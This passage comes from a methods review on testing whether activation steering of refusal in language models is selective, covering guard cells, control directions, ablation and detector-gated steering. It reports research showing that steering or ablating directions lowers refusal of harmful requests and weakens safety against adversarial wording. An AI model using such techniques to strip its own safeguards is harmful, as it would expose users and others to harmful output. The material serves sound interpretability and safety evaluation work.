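This calculation treats the 12 results as independent, but they probably are not. If they come from three models and four datasets, the four results for each model may all use the same steering direction, and the three results for each dataset use the same prompts. In the extreme case where the 12 results are really six results counted twice, the count becomes 5 out of 6 and p rises to 0.22. Combining the results into one per model would leave only three, and p would be 0.25 even if all three agreed.

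Lewis shows how much this can matter. In one comparison of 169 programming tasks, the number that the agent solved rose from 43 to 72 (McNemar's test, p < 0.0001). But many of the tasks came from the same software projects, and when Lewis averaged the results within each project and corrected for six comparisons, the increase was no longer significant. The evidence for an improvement on new projects is therefore weaker than the first p-value suggests. The increase was not necessarily due to chance, though, since it lost significance partly because averaging leaves fewer units to test.

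Prompts within a cell can depend on one another too, for example when a team writes several from one template. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* deals with the same problem in interviews, where each patient and relative answered many questions. It uses an adjusted McNemar test that first computes the net change within each group:

χ² = (Σ dₖ)² / Σ dₖ², with dₖ = (bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ,

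where bₖ and cₖ count the changes in each direction in group k, and nₖ is the number of pairs in that group.

Suppose the 50 harmful prompts in the worked example came from ten templates with five prompts each. If all five prompts from two templates changed to compliance, one prompt from a third did too, and one from a fourth changed to refusal, the values of dₖ are 1, 1, 0.2 and −0.2, and the other six are zero. Then χ² = 4/2.08 = 1.92, which gives p of about 0.17 instead of 0.006. There are still 11 new cases of compliance, but ten of them come from two templates, so they are weaker evidence of how steering would affect harmful requests in general. For a guard cell, that is a reason to test more templates, because the higher p-value does not show that the steering is safe.

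### A paired study of missing visual evidence

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* follows much of this procedure. It tested three models that process images and text on 900 questions about 176 images. No question could be answered from its image, because each one depended on missing context, assumed something false, asked for a subjective judgement or described things too vaguely. The right response was to decline and explain that the image did not provide enough evidence.

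The researchers derived the steering direction from the difference between questions that each unmodified model refused and questions that it answered, matched by category. They chose the layer and strength using a separate set of 250 questions, and none of the test images appeared in their earlier data. They compared steered and unsteered responses to the same questions. The table shows the changes when no instruction was added.

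| Model | Answer to evidence-based refusal | Answer to generic refusal | Refusal to answer | Net rise in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 61 | 29 | 18 | 72 (8.0 points) |
| InternVL3-8B | 32 | 28 | 20 | 40 (4.4 points) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54 | 31 | 38 | 47 (5.2 points) |

Sign tests on 90 changes against 18, 60 against 20 and 85 against 38 all give p below 0.0001. These values are somewhat too small, because several questions share each image. The researchers instead calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole images, and all three intervals exclude zero. The effect also carried over to other instructions, with refusals rising by 1.1 to 15.1 points in all 21 combinations of model and instruction. Of the 21 confidence intervals, 20 exclude zero.

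Roughly a third to a half of the new refusals gave no reason related to the image. The changes from refusal to answer may not come from the direction itself, since random pushes of the same size caused more of them in all three models. Because replies that both refused and attempted an answer could make the counts less reliable, the researchers repeated the comparisons without them. This reduced the rise for InternVL3-2B from 8.0 to 7.1 points but did not change the overall pattern.

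The guard cell is the weak part of the design. The researchers asked each model to describe 176 images in four ways, and no model refused any of the 704 requests, with or without steering. If each image counts as one independent unit, this result rules out a refusal rate above about 1.7% for requests of this kind. On 650 questions from MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with images, steering changed each model's accuracy by less than half a point. The intervals for this change lie within 1.4 points of zero for all three models, so they would have met a two-point margin if the researchers had set one in advance.

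The researchers write that these controls "are not an equivalence test" and do not show selectivity for answerable questions in general. They also note that the study has no answerable questions matched to the unanswerable ones. A request to describe a picture is so easy that it may not reveal even severe over-refusal. The researchers also trained versions of the models to refuse. Some of these declined about 95% of the unanswerable questions, and none of those refused a description request either. A matched guard question would ask for a similar detail about the same image. For example, if the unanswerable question asks who bought a visible coat, the guard question could ask what colour the coat is.

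## Which control directions and ablations does a selectivity claim need?

A guard cell shows whether steering changes responses to other prompts, but not whether the result depends on the chosen direction. To test that, researchers repeat the experiment with control directions that lack the meaning of interest. They need both checks because a direction can outperform every control and still be blunt, and steering along an arbitrary direction can look selective if it mostly changes borderline responses, as in Sadeghi and Becker's abstention experiment.

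It therefore makes sense to run the controls on both cells. For every direction v, compute

S(v) = (change in the target cell) − (change in the guard cell),

and compare the steering direction's S with the values for the controls. Most of the studies below compare only the intended behaviour, so they say more about whether an effect depends on the direction than about which prompts it reaches.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
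|---|---|
| Random direction | Any push of this size would have the same effect |
| Random direction within the main activation subspace | Any push along the lines where activations vary most would do |
| Direction from scrambled pairs | Any direction computed from these prompts would do |
| Direction for another concept | Any meaningful direction would do |
| Reversed direction | Steering only damages the model, whichever way it points |
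| Ablation, with a control ablation | The direction can cause the behaviour, but the model does not normally use it |
| Changed answer labels | The direction favours a letter or word instead of a meaning |

### Matching the size of the push

Researchers usually give a control direction the same length as the steering direction. But two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. Like Sadeghi and Becker, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the disturbance instead. They measure how far steering moves the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts:

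κ = average of KL(p ‖ p′),

where p and p′ are the probabilities without and with steering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. For a small push of strength c along v,

κ ≈ ½ c² (vᵀFv),

where the matrix F records how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. Matching lengths leaves vᵀFv free to vary, whereas matching κ takes it into account. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour they were testing.

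### The SteerCheck audit

The steering direction in the audit was meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' false claims. It came from paired examples. If dᵢ is the activation on the positive example of pair i minus the activation on the negative one, the direction is the average of the dᵢ, scaled to length one. Luo and colleagues compared it with 320 controls from each of three families:

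- Random directions: v = z/‖z‖, where each coordinate of z is an independent draw from a normal distribution.
- Random directions within the main activation subspace: v = Ua/‖Ua‖, where the columns of U are the eight directions along which the activations vary most, and a holds eight random draws.
- Directions from sign-scrambled pairs: v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.

Scrambling keeps the prompts, the pairing and the averaging, and removes only the consistent labeling of which example in each pair is positive.

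The score measured how strongly the model preferred the intended answer in a forced choice, averaged over 128 items. Steering raised it by 4.23.

| Controls | 95th percentile of their effects | Controls that beat steering | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with steering direction | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
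| Scrambled pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01, so the direction passed against the first two families and failed against the third. Random controls still raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering effect. If the only comparison had been with the unsteered model, that increase would have counted as an effect of the direction.

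The p-value for each family is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1),

where B is the number of controls and k is the number that do at least as well as the steering direction. Holm's method then corrects for testing three families. It multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next by two, leaves the largest as it is, and raises any corrected value that would fall below an earlier one. With no controls ahead, the corrected value is 3 × 1/321 = 0.009. An earlier run used 100 controls per family, so the smallest possible corrected value was 3/101, or about 0.03, and no direction could have passed.

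The audit also required steering to beat the controls on the items where it worked worst, measured by the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects. That value was −1.5, so steering pushed at least seven items clearly the wrong way. Steering failed this requirement against all three control families. Luo and colleagues do not know how sensitive this requirement is to a real difference, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence against it.

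### Why scrambled directions can resemble the original

Suppose four pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0). If scrambling reverses the second pair, the average becomes (1.5, 0.5), which is about half as long but has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original. Once the researchers rescale it, the control is nearly a copy of the direction it is supposed to test. Reversing the other three pairs instead gives a control that points in nearly the opposite direction to the original.

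Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for how widely the cosines spread:

standard deviation of cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u)/rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where u is the steering direction at length one and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. In the example, A is 3/√10 = 0.95. Adding more pairs does not help, because the scrambled average and its component along u shrink at the same rate. For the audited direction, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of layer and prompt set in two Qwen models, simulated values ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

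All four scrambled controls that beat the steering direction had a cosine of 0.80 or more with it. The test cannot distinguish a direction from very similar ones, so failing the test against the scrambled controls is weak evidence that the steering direction lacks a specific effect. The test is still valid if the order within each pair is arbitrary under the hypothesis of no effect.

This problem may be worst for the directions that steer most reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering succeeds more often when the pair differences agree with the overall direction, and the same agreement makes A large. Giving exactly half of the pairs each sign might help, because it cancels any component that all the pairs share equally. Luo and colleagues used a balanced design of this kind in a later experiment but did not measure how much alignment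 remained.

Across the 960 controls, the steering effect also varied with a direction's cosine with the original. Controls with a cosine near zero produced 29% of the effect on average. Those near 0.3 produced 73%, and those near 0.9 produced 97%, while those near −0.9 had a strong effect in the opposite direction. Direction clearly matters, but many directions would work almost as well as the original. These results pool three families of controls and cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

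### What a pass and a failure can mean

A demanding test is informative only if some direction can pass it. A direction that makes a model continue English text in French passed the full test on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, including the part about the worst-affected items. A direction for less toxic text passed on DeepSeek but not on Qwen. None of these three passes held up under a check that allowed for a small departure from the randomness the test assumes.

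Luo and colleagues also built directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the score (the direction that raises it fastest). Under a somewhat different pass rule, the test detected these directions only when the cosine reached 0.20. The real steering direction had a cosine of 0.15, so a direction as good as that one could easily fail the test.

The most useful result for selectivity came from presenting each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user in all four combinations. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as we would expect if steering had made the model more contrary in general. The prompts with a correct user served as a guard cell, revealing a problem that control directions alone could have missed.

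### Do other studies find specific directions?

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. At 109 combinations of settings, it compares steering directions with three kinds of control: directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions that disturb unrelated prompts equally. The average gain was 0.124 with the steering directions and close to zero with each control.

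For shuffled labels, though, we would expect an average near zero even if many of the controls were near copies, because about half of them should point the opposite way. It is more informative to count how often steering beats the strongest controls. Steering exceeded the 97.5th percentile of controls of equal length in 72.5% of the settings. Each comparison used only 20 controls, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. The study concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions, but not that each direction is the only one that represents its behaviour.

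A random direction can also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82, while four comparison directions of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random direction only 0.18, but three other structured directions reached 0.61 to 0.67. With only the random control, the Qwen vector would have seemed specific to its task. For refusal, a good structured control would be a direction for another reason to decline or one for a general change in tone.

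### When the random direction changes the behaviour

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* shows why a study should report what its controls do instead of assuming they do nothing. The researchers steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, using a direction from a probe that predicts whether the next event will be "social", meaning that it changes the relationships between characters. They used the same random seeds to generate 100 stories under each of four conditions: no steering, steering forwards, steering backwards, and steering along one random direction orthogonal to the probe direction.

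The table shows the change in the share of social events, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards against no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Backwards against no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random against no steering | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Forwards against random | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Backwards against random | −17.8 | −24.9 |

The random direction lowered the share at both strengths, with uncorrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.004. About a quarter of the apparent effect of steering backwards could therefore come from disturbing the model in general. With only one random direction, we can't tell whether most random directions would do this.

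The researchers ran sign-flip tests on the difference between the two stories for each seed. They sampled 100,000 random combinations of signs because 100 pairs allow too many to list. At one of the weaker strengths, steering in one direction raised the share by 5.9 points and steering in the other lowered it by 5.6, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. But Holm's correction for testing both directions raised the smaller p-value from about 0.027 to 0.055, so neither change was significant at the 0.05 level.

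A pilot with Gemma shows why it is useful to test both directions. At a moderately high strength, steering backwards lowered the share of social events by 13.9 points, but steering forwards also lowered it, by 11.7 points, and most of the stories under both conditions had degenerated. The backward result alone would have looked like a success. Even in OLMo, steering affected more than its target. At the highest strength, steering forwards reduced events inside characters' minds by 16.1 points and events in the physical world by 24.5 points. An event can have more than one label, so these falls were not an automatic result of the rise in social events.

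### Ablation with three arms

Unlike addition, ablation tests whether an unsteered model relies on a direction. A basic design compares the intact model, the model with that direction ablated, and the model with a control direction ablated.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used this design on a behaviour related to refusal. Llama-3.3-70B responded to 42 of 100 requests with a mildly unkind or inappropriate premise by asking for clarification instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali computed a difference-of-means direction from half of the requests and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Adding the direction raised the rate of clarification requests from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

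| Requests for clarification, out of 50 | First test half | Second test half |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 21 | 23 |
| Direction ablated | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction ablated | 19 | 23 |

In the first half, 14 responses changed from clarification to something else and 2 changed the other way (McNemar's exact test, p = 0.004). In the second half, 18 changed from clarification and none changed the other way (p = 0.000008). Ablating the random direction, the control, changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first half and 44 of the 50 in the second, but left the behaviour almost unchanged.

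The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the estimate is stable, but the direction could still represent a confound present in both halves. The ambiguity of the requests is a plausible confound. A probe on the activations of a much smaller Llama model, which had written none of these responses, predicted with 72% balanced accuracy which requests would lead the large model to ask for clarification.

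The random arm is also a weaker control than it looks, because ablating a random direction usually removes much less from the activations than ablating a difference of means, even when both directions have length one. This model's activations have 8,192 coordinates, so a random direction accounts on average for only 1/8,192 of an activation's squared length, and a difference of means will usually account for far more. Ablating a direction for an unrelated concept that removes a similar amount would be a fairer comparison.

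A control ablation also needs to match the location of the damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares intact, randomly ablated and selectively ablated models, and removes weights proportionally across layers so that damage to one critical layer cannot explain the result. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) warns that any removal can put a model in a state unlike those it encountered in training, so it treats ablation as a stress test rather than as evidence of what the removed part normally does.

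### Why surviving cases matter

After ablation, there were 9 requests for clarification in Jalal-Kamali's first half, of which 7 had been there before and 2 were new. All 5 in the second half had been there before. These cases show that the direction accounts for much of the behaviour but not all. The estimated direction may be slightly off, or the model may have another way to reach the same response.

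Surviving refusals also help define the claim. If they all concern one topic, the direction may represent a reason for refusing that doesn't apply to that topic. Researchers want refusals to survive in a guard cell, but the result counts only if the same refusals also survive when the prompts are reworded.

### Ablating other concepts

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, used unrelated concepts as controls in a study of language models that refuse or evade questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Frank ablated a political direction and compared the result with ablating a sentiment direction, a formality direction, and a random direction, each at six layers of five models. Frank's percentages correspond to the following numbers of prompts.

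| Model | Prompts | Refused without ablation | Largest change under any control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 48 | 2 | 2 |

Frank concludes that the effect is specific in all five models because ablating the political direction eliminated refusal and no control changed it by more than 8.3 percentage points. The counts support this much better for Qwen3-8B than for the others. Phi-4-mini refused only three prompts at baseline, so ablating the political direction could remove at most three refusals. The sentiment control raised the count to seven, a change of four prompts that Frank describes as one. In DeepSeek, the largest control effect was as big as the largest possible effect of the political direction.

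The choice of political direction also matters. A version that Frank built from a wider range of topics reduced refusal in Qwen3-8B by only about 5.2 points, from 23.6% to about 18.4%. The largest control effect was 2.8 points.

When Frank ablated the political direction in Qwen3-8B at a range of strengths, the model stopped refusing, but 39% of its responses described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave the wrong date. Counting only refusals would have missed these errors. Ablating a safety direction produced no wrong events, and neither did ablating the political direction in three other models, so the errors seem to come from how Qwen3-8B stores this information.

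Frank's results also show that directions built from a few prompts can be misleading. With 8 pairs of safety prompts, the political and safety directions in Yi-1.5-9B had a cosine similarity of 0.83, which suggested that the two kinds of refusal were closely linked. With 120 pairs, the similarity fell to 0.06. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

### Cross-ablation

If ablating a component reduces one behaviour more than another, the first behaviour may simply be more fragile. Cross-ablation addresses this by ablating two components one at a time and measuring both behaviours each time. If component A mainly affects behaviour A, and component B mainly affects behaviour B, a difference in fragility can't explain both results.

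Khindkar and Povarova studied two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. They removed the 250 sparse autoencoder features most associated with harmful requests, then the 250 most associated with questions about the model's own instructions.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about instructions refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% | 0% |
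| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Removing random features left the rates at their original levels. This is close to the pattern that separate components would produce, and it is more selective than ablating a whole safety direction across refusal categories. But the samples were small. Even in the largest cells, which had 20 prompts, seeing no changes is compatible with a true change rate of 14%.

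The fall from 100% to 35% also overstates what happened, because the classifier that produced it searches for stock phrases. When a language model judged the responses to questions about instructions, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, softer deflections rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% were neither. On a separate 0-to-5 compliance scale, removing the self-reference features raised the average by 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.55. The component therefore affected how the model declined more clearly than whether it declined. Removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85, with an interval that excluded zero.

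The separation also depended on the layer. In the middle of the network, removing harm features had almost no effect on questions about instructions. Removing them at a later layer raised compliance with those questions by 0.65, nearly as much as the 0.75 for harmful requests. Khindkar and Povarova interpret this difference between layers as evidence for two mechanisms, and suggest that the later layer represents the language of refusal more than its cause. The later layer's result is also consistent with two separate signals that feed a shared process. Either way, a claim of selectivity from this kind of test applies only to the layer tested.

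### Does steering move a meaning or a letter?

Many steering tests use multiple-choice questions. If the intended answer was always option C when the researchers built the direction, the direction might make the model favour "C" whichever answer has that label. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the direction fixed and changing the labels.

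In their main task, the model judges whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built each direction with the answers labelled A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. If the labels then change so that A stands for "expected", a direction meant to favour "expected" should favour A if it follows the meaning, but still favour C if it follows the letter. The table shows the average effects in four models, after subtracting the effects of random directions.

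| A / B / C stand for | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The two explanations predict the same result under the original labels. Under every other assignment, steering followed the letters more than the meanings, and in two cases it pushed the model away from the intended meaning. The random-direction control couldn't have revealed this, because a direction that favours a letter also outperforms random directions.

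Gao and colleagues traced the effect to a small part of the direction, the part that most directly changes the model's preference between option labels. It made up 15.4% of the direction's squared length but retained 96.3% of the effect on the letters. That effect almost disappeared when they took the activations before the model had seen the answer options.

The effect was weaker when the labels were X, Y and Z or numbers, and in those cases Qwen followed meanings more than labels. Steering also followed meaning under all five new assignments on a task about whether actions are good or bad.

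Gao and colleagues tested a published refusal direction on two Llama-2 models. Steering along it produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no detectable increase in refusal in open replies (−0.13, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). A sycophancy direction showed the reverse pattern. A refusal test that relies on a letter, a "yes" or "no", or the first token of a stock phrase therefore needs a version with different labels and another with open replies.

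### Written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so steering can also affect the reply through that reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied this in one such model, using harmful requests that the model refused without steering. Steering away from refusal had the least effect when they kept the model's original reasoning, more when they removed it, and the most when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. Part of the effect remained when they kept this new reasoning but switched the steering off.

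The reasoning text can counteract a steering effect or carry it forward. A test that keeps the reasoning fixed measures only the direct effect on the answer, while a test that lets the model rewrite it measures the total effect, which is closer to ordinary use. A guard cell might therefore look well protected when the reasoning is fixed but fail when the model reasons afresh.

Apart from the steering, the baseline needs the same conditions as the steered run. Yang and colleagues do not report what the unsteered model does without its reasoning, so some of the increase in that condition may come from removing the reasoning rather than from steering. They also used no random directions or harmless requests, so the experiment provides no evidence on selectivity. In their check of 50 responses, searching for stock phrases identified only 36% of the refusals, while a trained classifier identified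 84%, another reason to be careful with phrase matching in these models.

### A protocol in order of execution

1. Set up the cells and the margin as for a paired-cell sign test, and choose the method of judging responses. Decide whether the model will rewrite its reasoning, and treat the baseline in the same way.
2. Build the direction from at least 60 pairs of prompts. Build it again from each half, and report how closely the two versions agree.
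3. Choose the layer and strength on separate prompts. Set the strength of each control so that it disturbs neutral prompts as much as the steering direction does.
4. Run the target and guard prompts without steering, with steering, with the direction reversed and with every control. With three families of controls and Holm's correction, each family needs at least 60 directions to make a threshold of 0.05 reachable, or 300 for 0.01.
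5. Compare S(v) for the steering direction with its values for the controls, and report the controls' cosines with the steering direction. Check the guard cell against its margin separately.
6. Ablate the direction, then a control direction that removes a similar amount. If the claim involves two components, remove each and measure both behaviours. Read the surviving refusals, and check the new answers for errors.
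7. Repeat the test with different answer labels and with open replies.
8. Before concluding that a direction is not selective, run the same test on an intervention known to be selective. If the test misses that one too, report the result as undetermined.

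## Can steering on refusal be made selective?

Simple steering can be fairly selective if researchers choose its strength with selectivity in mind. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) steered four models to reduce over-refusal. The models still handled most plainly worded harmful requests safely, but they became much less robust to adversarial wording. Other methods steer the model only on some prompts, or steer it differently depending on the prompt. These can do better, but most of their selectivity seems to come from the detector that picks the prompts, and detectors work better on some new kinds of prompt than on others.

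### The best case for simple steering

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics. Control specificity means it preserves closely related behaviour, in this case refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means it also preserves that related behaviour on other kinds of prompts, such as those worded to get round refusals.

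The table shows the results for the difference of means, one of five steering methods compared on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The benign prompts resemble harmful ones, and a response counts as safe if a classifier finds no harmful content in it.

| Model | Benign prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses with adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% to 92% | 97% to 93% | 55% to 27% |
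| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% to 94% | 88% to 86% | 60% to 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% to 100% | 95% to 87% | 92% to 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% to 81% | 92% to 96% | 60% to 44% |

The models mostly kept their general ability. With the difference-of-means vector, the largest drop was 7 points on MMLU, for Llama-3.1-8B, and it was not statistically significant. A vector trained directly on example responses did worse, lowering Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points and, on a second over-refusal test, reducing the share of benign prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered by 21 points.

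Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserved safety on plain harmful requests, partly because most of the drops in safety were not statistically significant. But if the largest acceptable drop were two percentage points, only Gemma's result would be clearly within that limit, even before allowing for sampling error.

These results still look better than most of the earlier ones, and a likely reason is how Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength. They used the one that gave the largest gap between compliance with benign and harmful validation prompts, which rules out strengths that change both equally. They also included refusals of harmful requests among the examples that the direction should favour, but leaving these out made little difference.

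On Llama-3.1-8B, a uniform shift of the refusal threshold could explain the result. Raising the share of benign prompts answered from 84% to 92% takes a shift of 0.41 standard deviations. The same shift would lower safety on plain harmful requests from 97% to 93%, which matches the observed drop. On Qwen, the corresponding shift would lower safety from 88% to about 73%, but safety fell only to 86%, so steering did better than a threshold shift would. The comparison is approximate because the safety score measures harmful content rather than refusal.

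### Why adversarial wording exposes the damage

Goyal and Daumé tested robustness by combining 25 adversarial prefixes with 100 harmful requests. All five methods lowered safety on these prompts in all four models, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that the unsteered models already handled many of these prompts badly, which suggests that many others were close to the threshold. Under the threshold model, the shift of 0.41 standard deviations would lower Llama-3.1-8B's safety from 55% to about 39%. It fell to 27%, so the threshold model explains only some of the drop.

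When Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations along the two directions of greatest variation, harmful requests with adversarial wording lay close to harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests could therefore make it more likely to answer these harmful ones too. This evidence is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the activation. They added the adversarial wording only to harmful requests, so the test can't show whether steering affected benign requests with the same wording as much.

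The same pattern appeared when they steered models to rely more on a passage supplied with a question. After steering, Llama-3.1-8B answered about as well as before when it had no passage, but its accuracy with a distracting passage fell from 46% to 25%.

One of the five methods, partial orthogonalisation, tries to build selectivity into the direction itself. It starts with a direction f for mistaken refusals and a direction t, of length one, for correct refusals. It then removes some or all of the overlap:

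w = f − λ(t·f) t,

where λ sets how much to remove, and ablates w from the activations. Safety on plain harmful requests changed by −3 to +5 points, a better result than the difference of means gave. With adversarial wording, safety still fell by 9 to 25 points. Li and Kasneci's optimised correction held up better against adversarial wording, but they applied it to vectors for other behaviours.

### Separating the detector from the direction

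Many of the proposed remedies have the form

h′ = h + g(x) α r,

where g(x) is a detector's output for prompt x. If g(x) is 0, the prompt passes through unsteered, and if it is 1, the model receives the full push.

A good detector can make even a blunt direction selective if steering is applied only when the detector fires. Suppose steering changes 90% of the responses it is applied to, in both the target and guard cells. If the detector fires on 80% of target prompts and 2% of guard prompts, steering changes 72% of responses in the target cell and 1.8% in the guard cell. In practice, the damage could be somewhat worse, because false alarms probably fall mostly on borderline prompts.

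Researchers can find out where the selectivity comes from by changing one part at a time. They can replace the detector's outputs with the correct labels to measure how much its mistakes reduce selectivity, or keep the detector and change the direction to measure how much the direction contributes. In Sadeghi and Becker's abstention experiment, adding a probe as the detector reduced the damage to correct answers while the direction stayed the same, so that improvement came from the detector.

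### Steering only when a detector fires

The simplest detector is a threshold. Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering, or CAST, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025). It compares a prompt's activation with a condition vector, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger steering:

g(x) = 1 if the similarity passes a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.

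In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared CAST with their own method, which aims to make models offer a safe alternative when they refuse. They found that CAST's detector fired on many ordinary mathematics questions. The table shows the effect on two models, measured with XSTest's safe prompts and the mathematics test GSM8K.

| Model | Method | Safe prompts answered | Mathematics accuracy |
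|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| | CAST | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| | ALTSTEER | 93.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| | CAST | 93.2% | 1.1% |
| | ALTSTEER | 95.2% | 83.2% |

A competing team ran this version of CAST, and calibrating its threshold on mathematics questions might have prevented the failure. Even so, the result shows that a detector can work on the prompts used to build it and fail on other, plainly harmless ones. Testing only on safe prompts about sensitive subjects would have missed the problem, since CAST's scores on those fell by only 4 to 6 points.

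ALTSTEER's detector averages the cosine similarity between the activation and a refusal direction over all L layers:

s(x) = (1/L) Σₗ cos(hₗ, rₗ),

and steers only if s(x) is above zero. Kwon and colleagues compute r by subtracting harmful requests that the model answers (HC) from harmful requests that it refuses (HR), so both sides of the contrast are harmful. When the detector fires, they add this refusal direction strongly at the start of the reply, then gradually shift towards a second direction for explanations and alternatives.

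On Llama, the detector flagged 76.5% of harmful requests, and 95.9% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it also flagged about 2% of the benign prompts. The benign set seems to have consisted of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 1,819 mathematics problems, so most of it was nowhere near borderline cases for refusal.

The 95.9% also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test, which was 39%. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 27 benign prompts for every harmful one. So for everyday use, a low false alarm rate matters more than a high share of correct alarms in a balanced test.

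Averaging over layers made the detector more reliable. A version that used only the layer where steering acts fired on every prompt in Qwen. The detector is still sensitive to its threshold, however. When Kwon and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0 to −0.1 on Qwen, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 98.9% to 41.1%.

### What the detector can't correct

ALTSTEER's detector measures how inclined the model is to refuse, not whether the request is harmful. It is therefore likely to miss harmful requests that the model answers, which are the requests to target when the aim is to increase refusal. ALTSTEER left Llama's refusal rates almost unchanged. On the largest set of clearly harmful instructions, the rate was 92.3% with ALTSTEER and 93.5% without it, but the share of responses that both refused and offered an alternative rose from 12.9% to 79.0%.

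Those longer responses also contained harmful information more often, which a count of refusals would miss. Across four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama's alternatives that contained harmful information rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. The model also offered alternatives three times as often, so the share of all harmful requests that received a harmful alternative rose from about 2% to 13%. The harmful requests serve as their own guard cell here, because steering was supposed to change the style of the responses while keeping them safe.

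The benefits also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B already offered alternatives in most of its refusals, so steering could add little. Mistral-7B refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. Steering raised the share of its responses that refused and offered an alternative from 38% to 49% on one set, but only from 42% to 43% on another. Steering also reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts that Mistral answered from 99.2% to 95.6%.

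### Making the push vanish on benign prompts

*AlphaSteer* (2026), by Sheng, Shen and colleagues, replaces the on/off decision with a push that depends continuously on the activation:

h′ = h + λMh, with Mh ≈ 0 for benign prompts,

where λ sets the strength. The matrix M turns each activation into its own steering vector. Training makes that vector point towards refusal on harmful prompts, while a null-space constraint keeps it near zero on benign ones. The null space of a set of activations consists of the directions along which none of them has any component.

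Suppose that all benign activations lie along the first of two coordinates, and let Mh = h₂r, where h₂ is the second coordinate. Steering then adds nothing to a benign activation of (3, 0), but adds 2r to a harmful one of (3, 2). In a real model, activations from enough varied benign prompts vary at least slightly in every direction, so the constraint can only restrict M to directions along which they vary very little.

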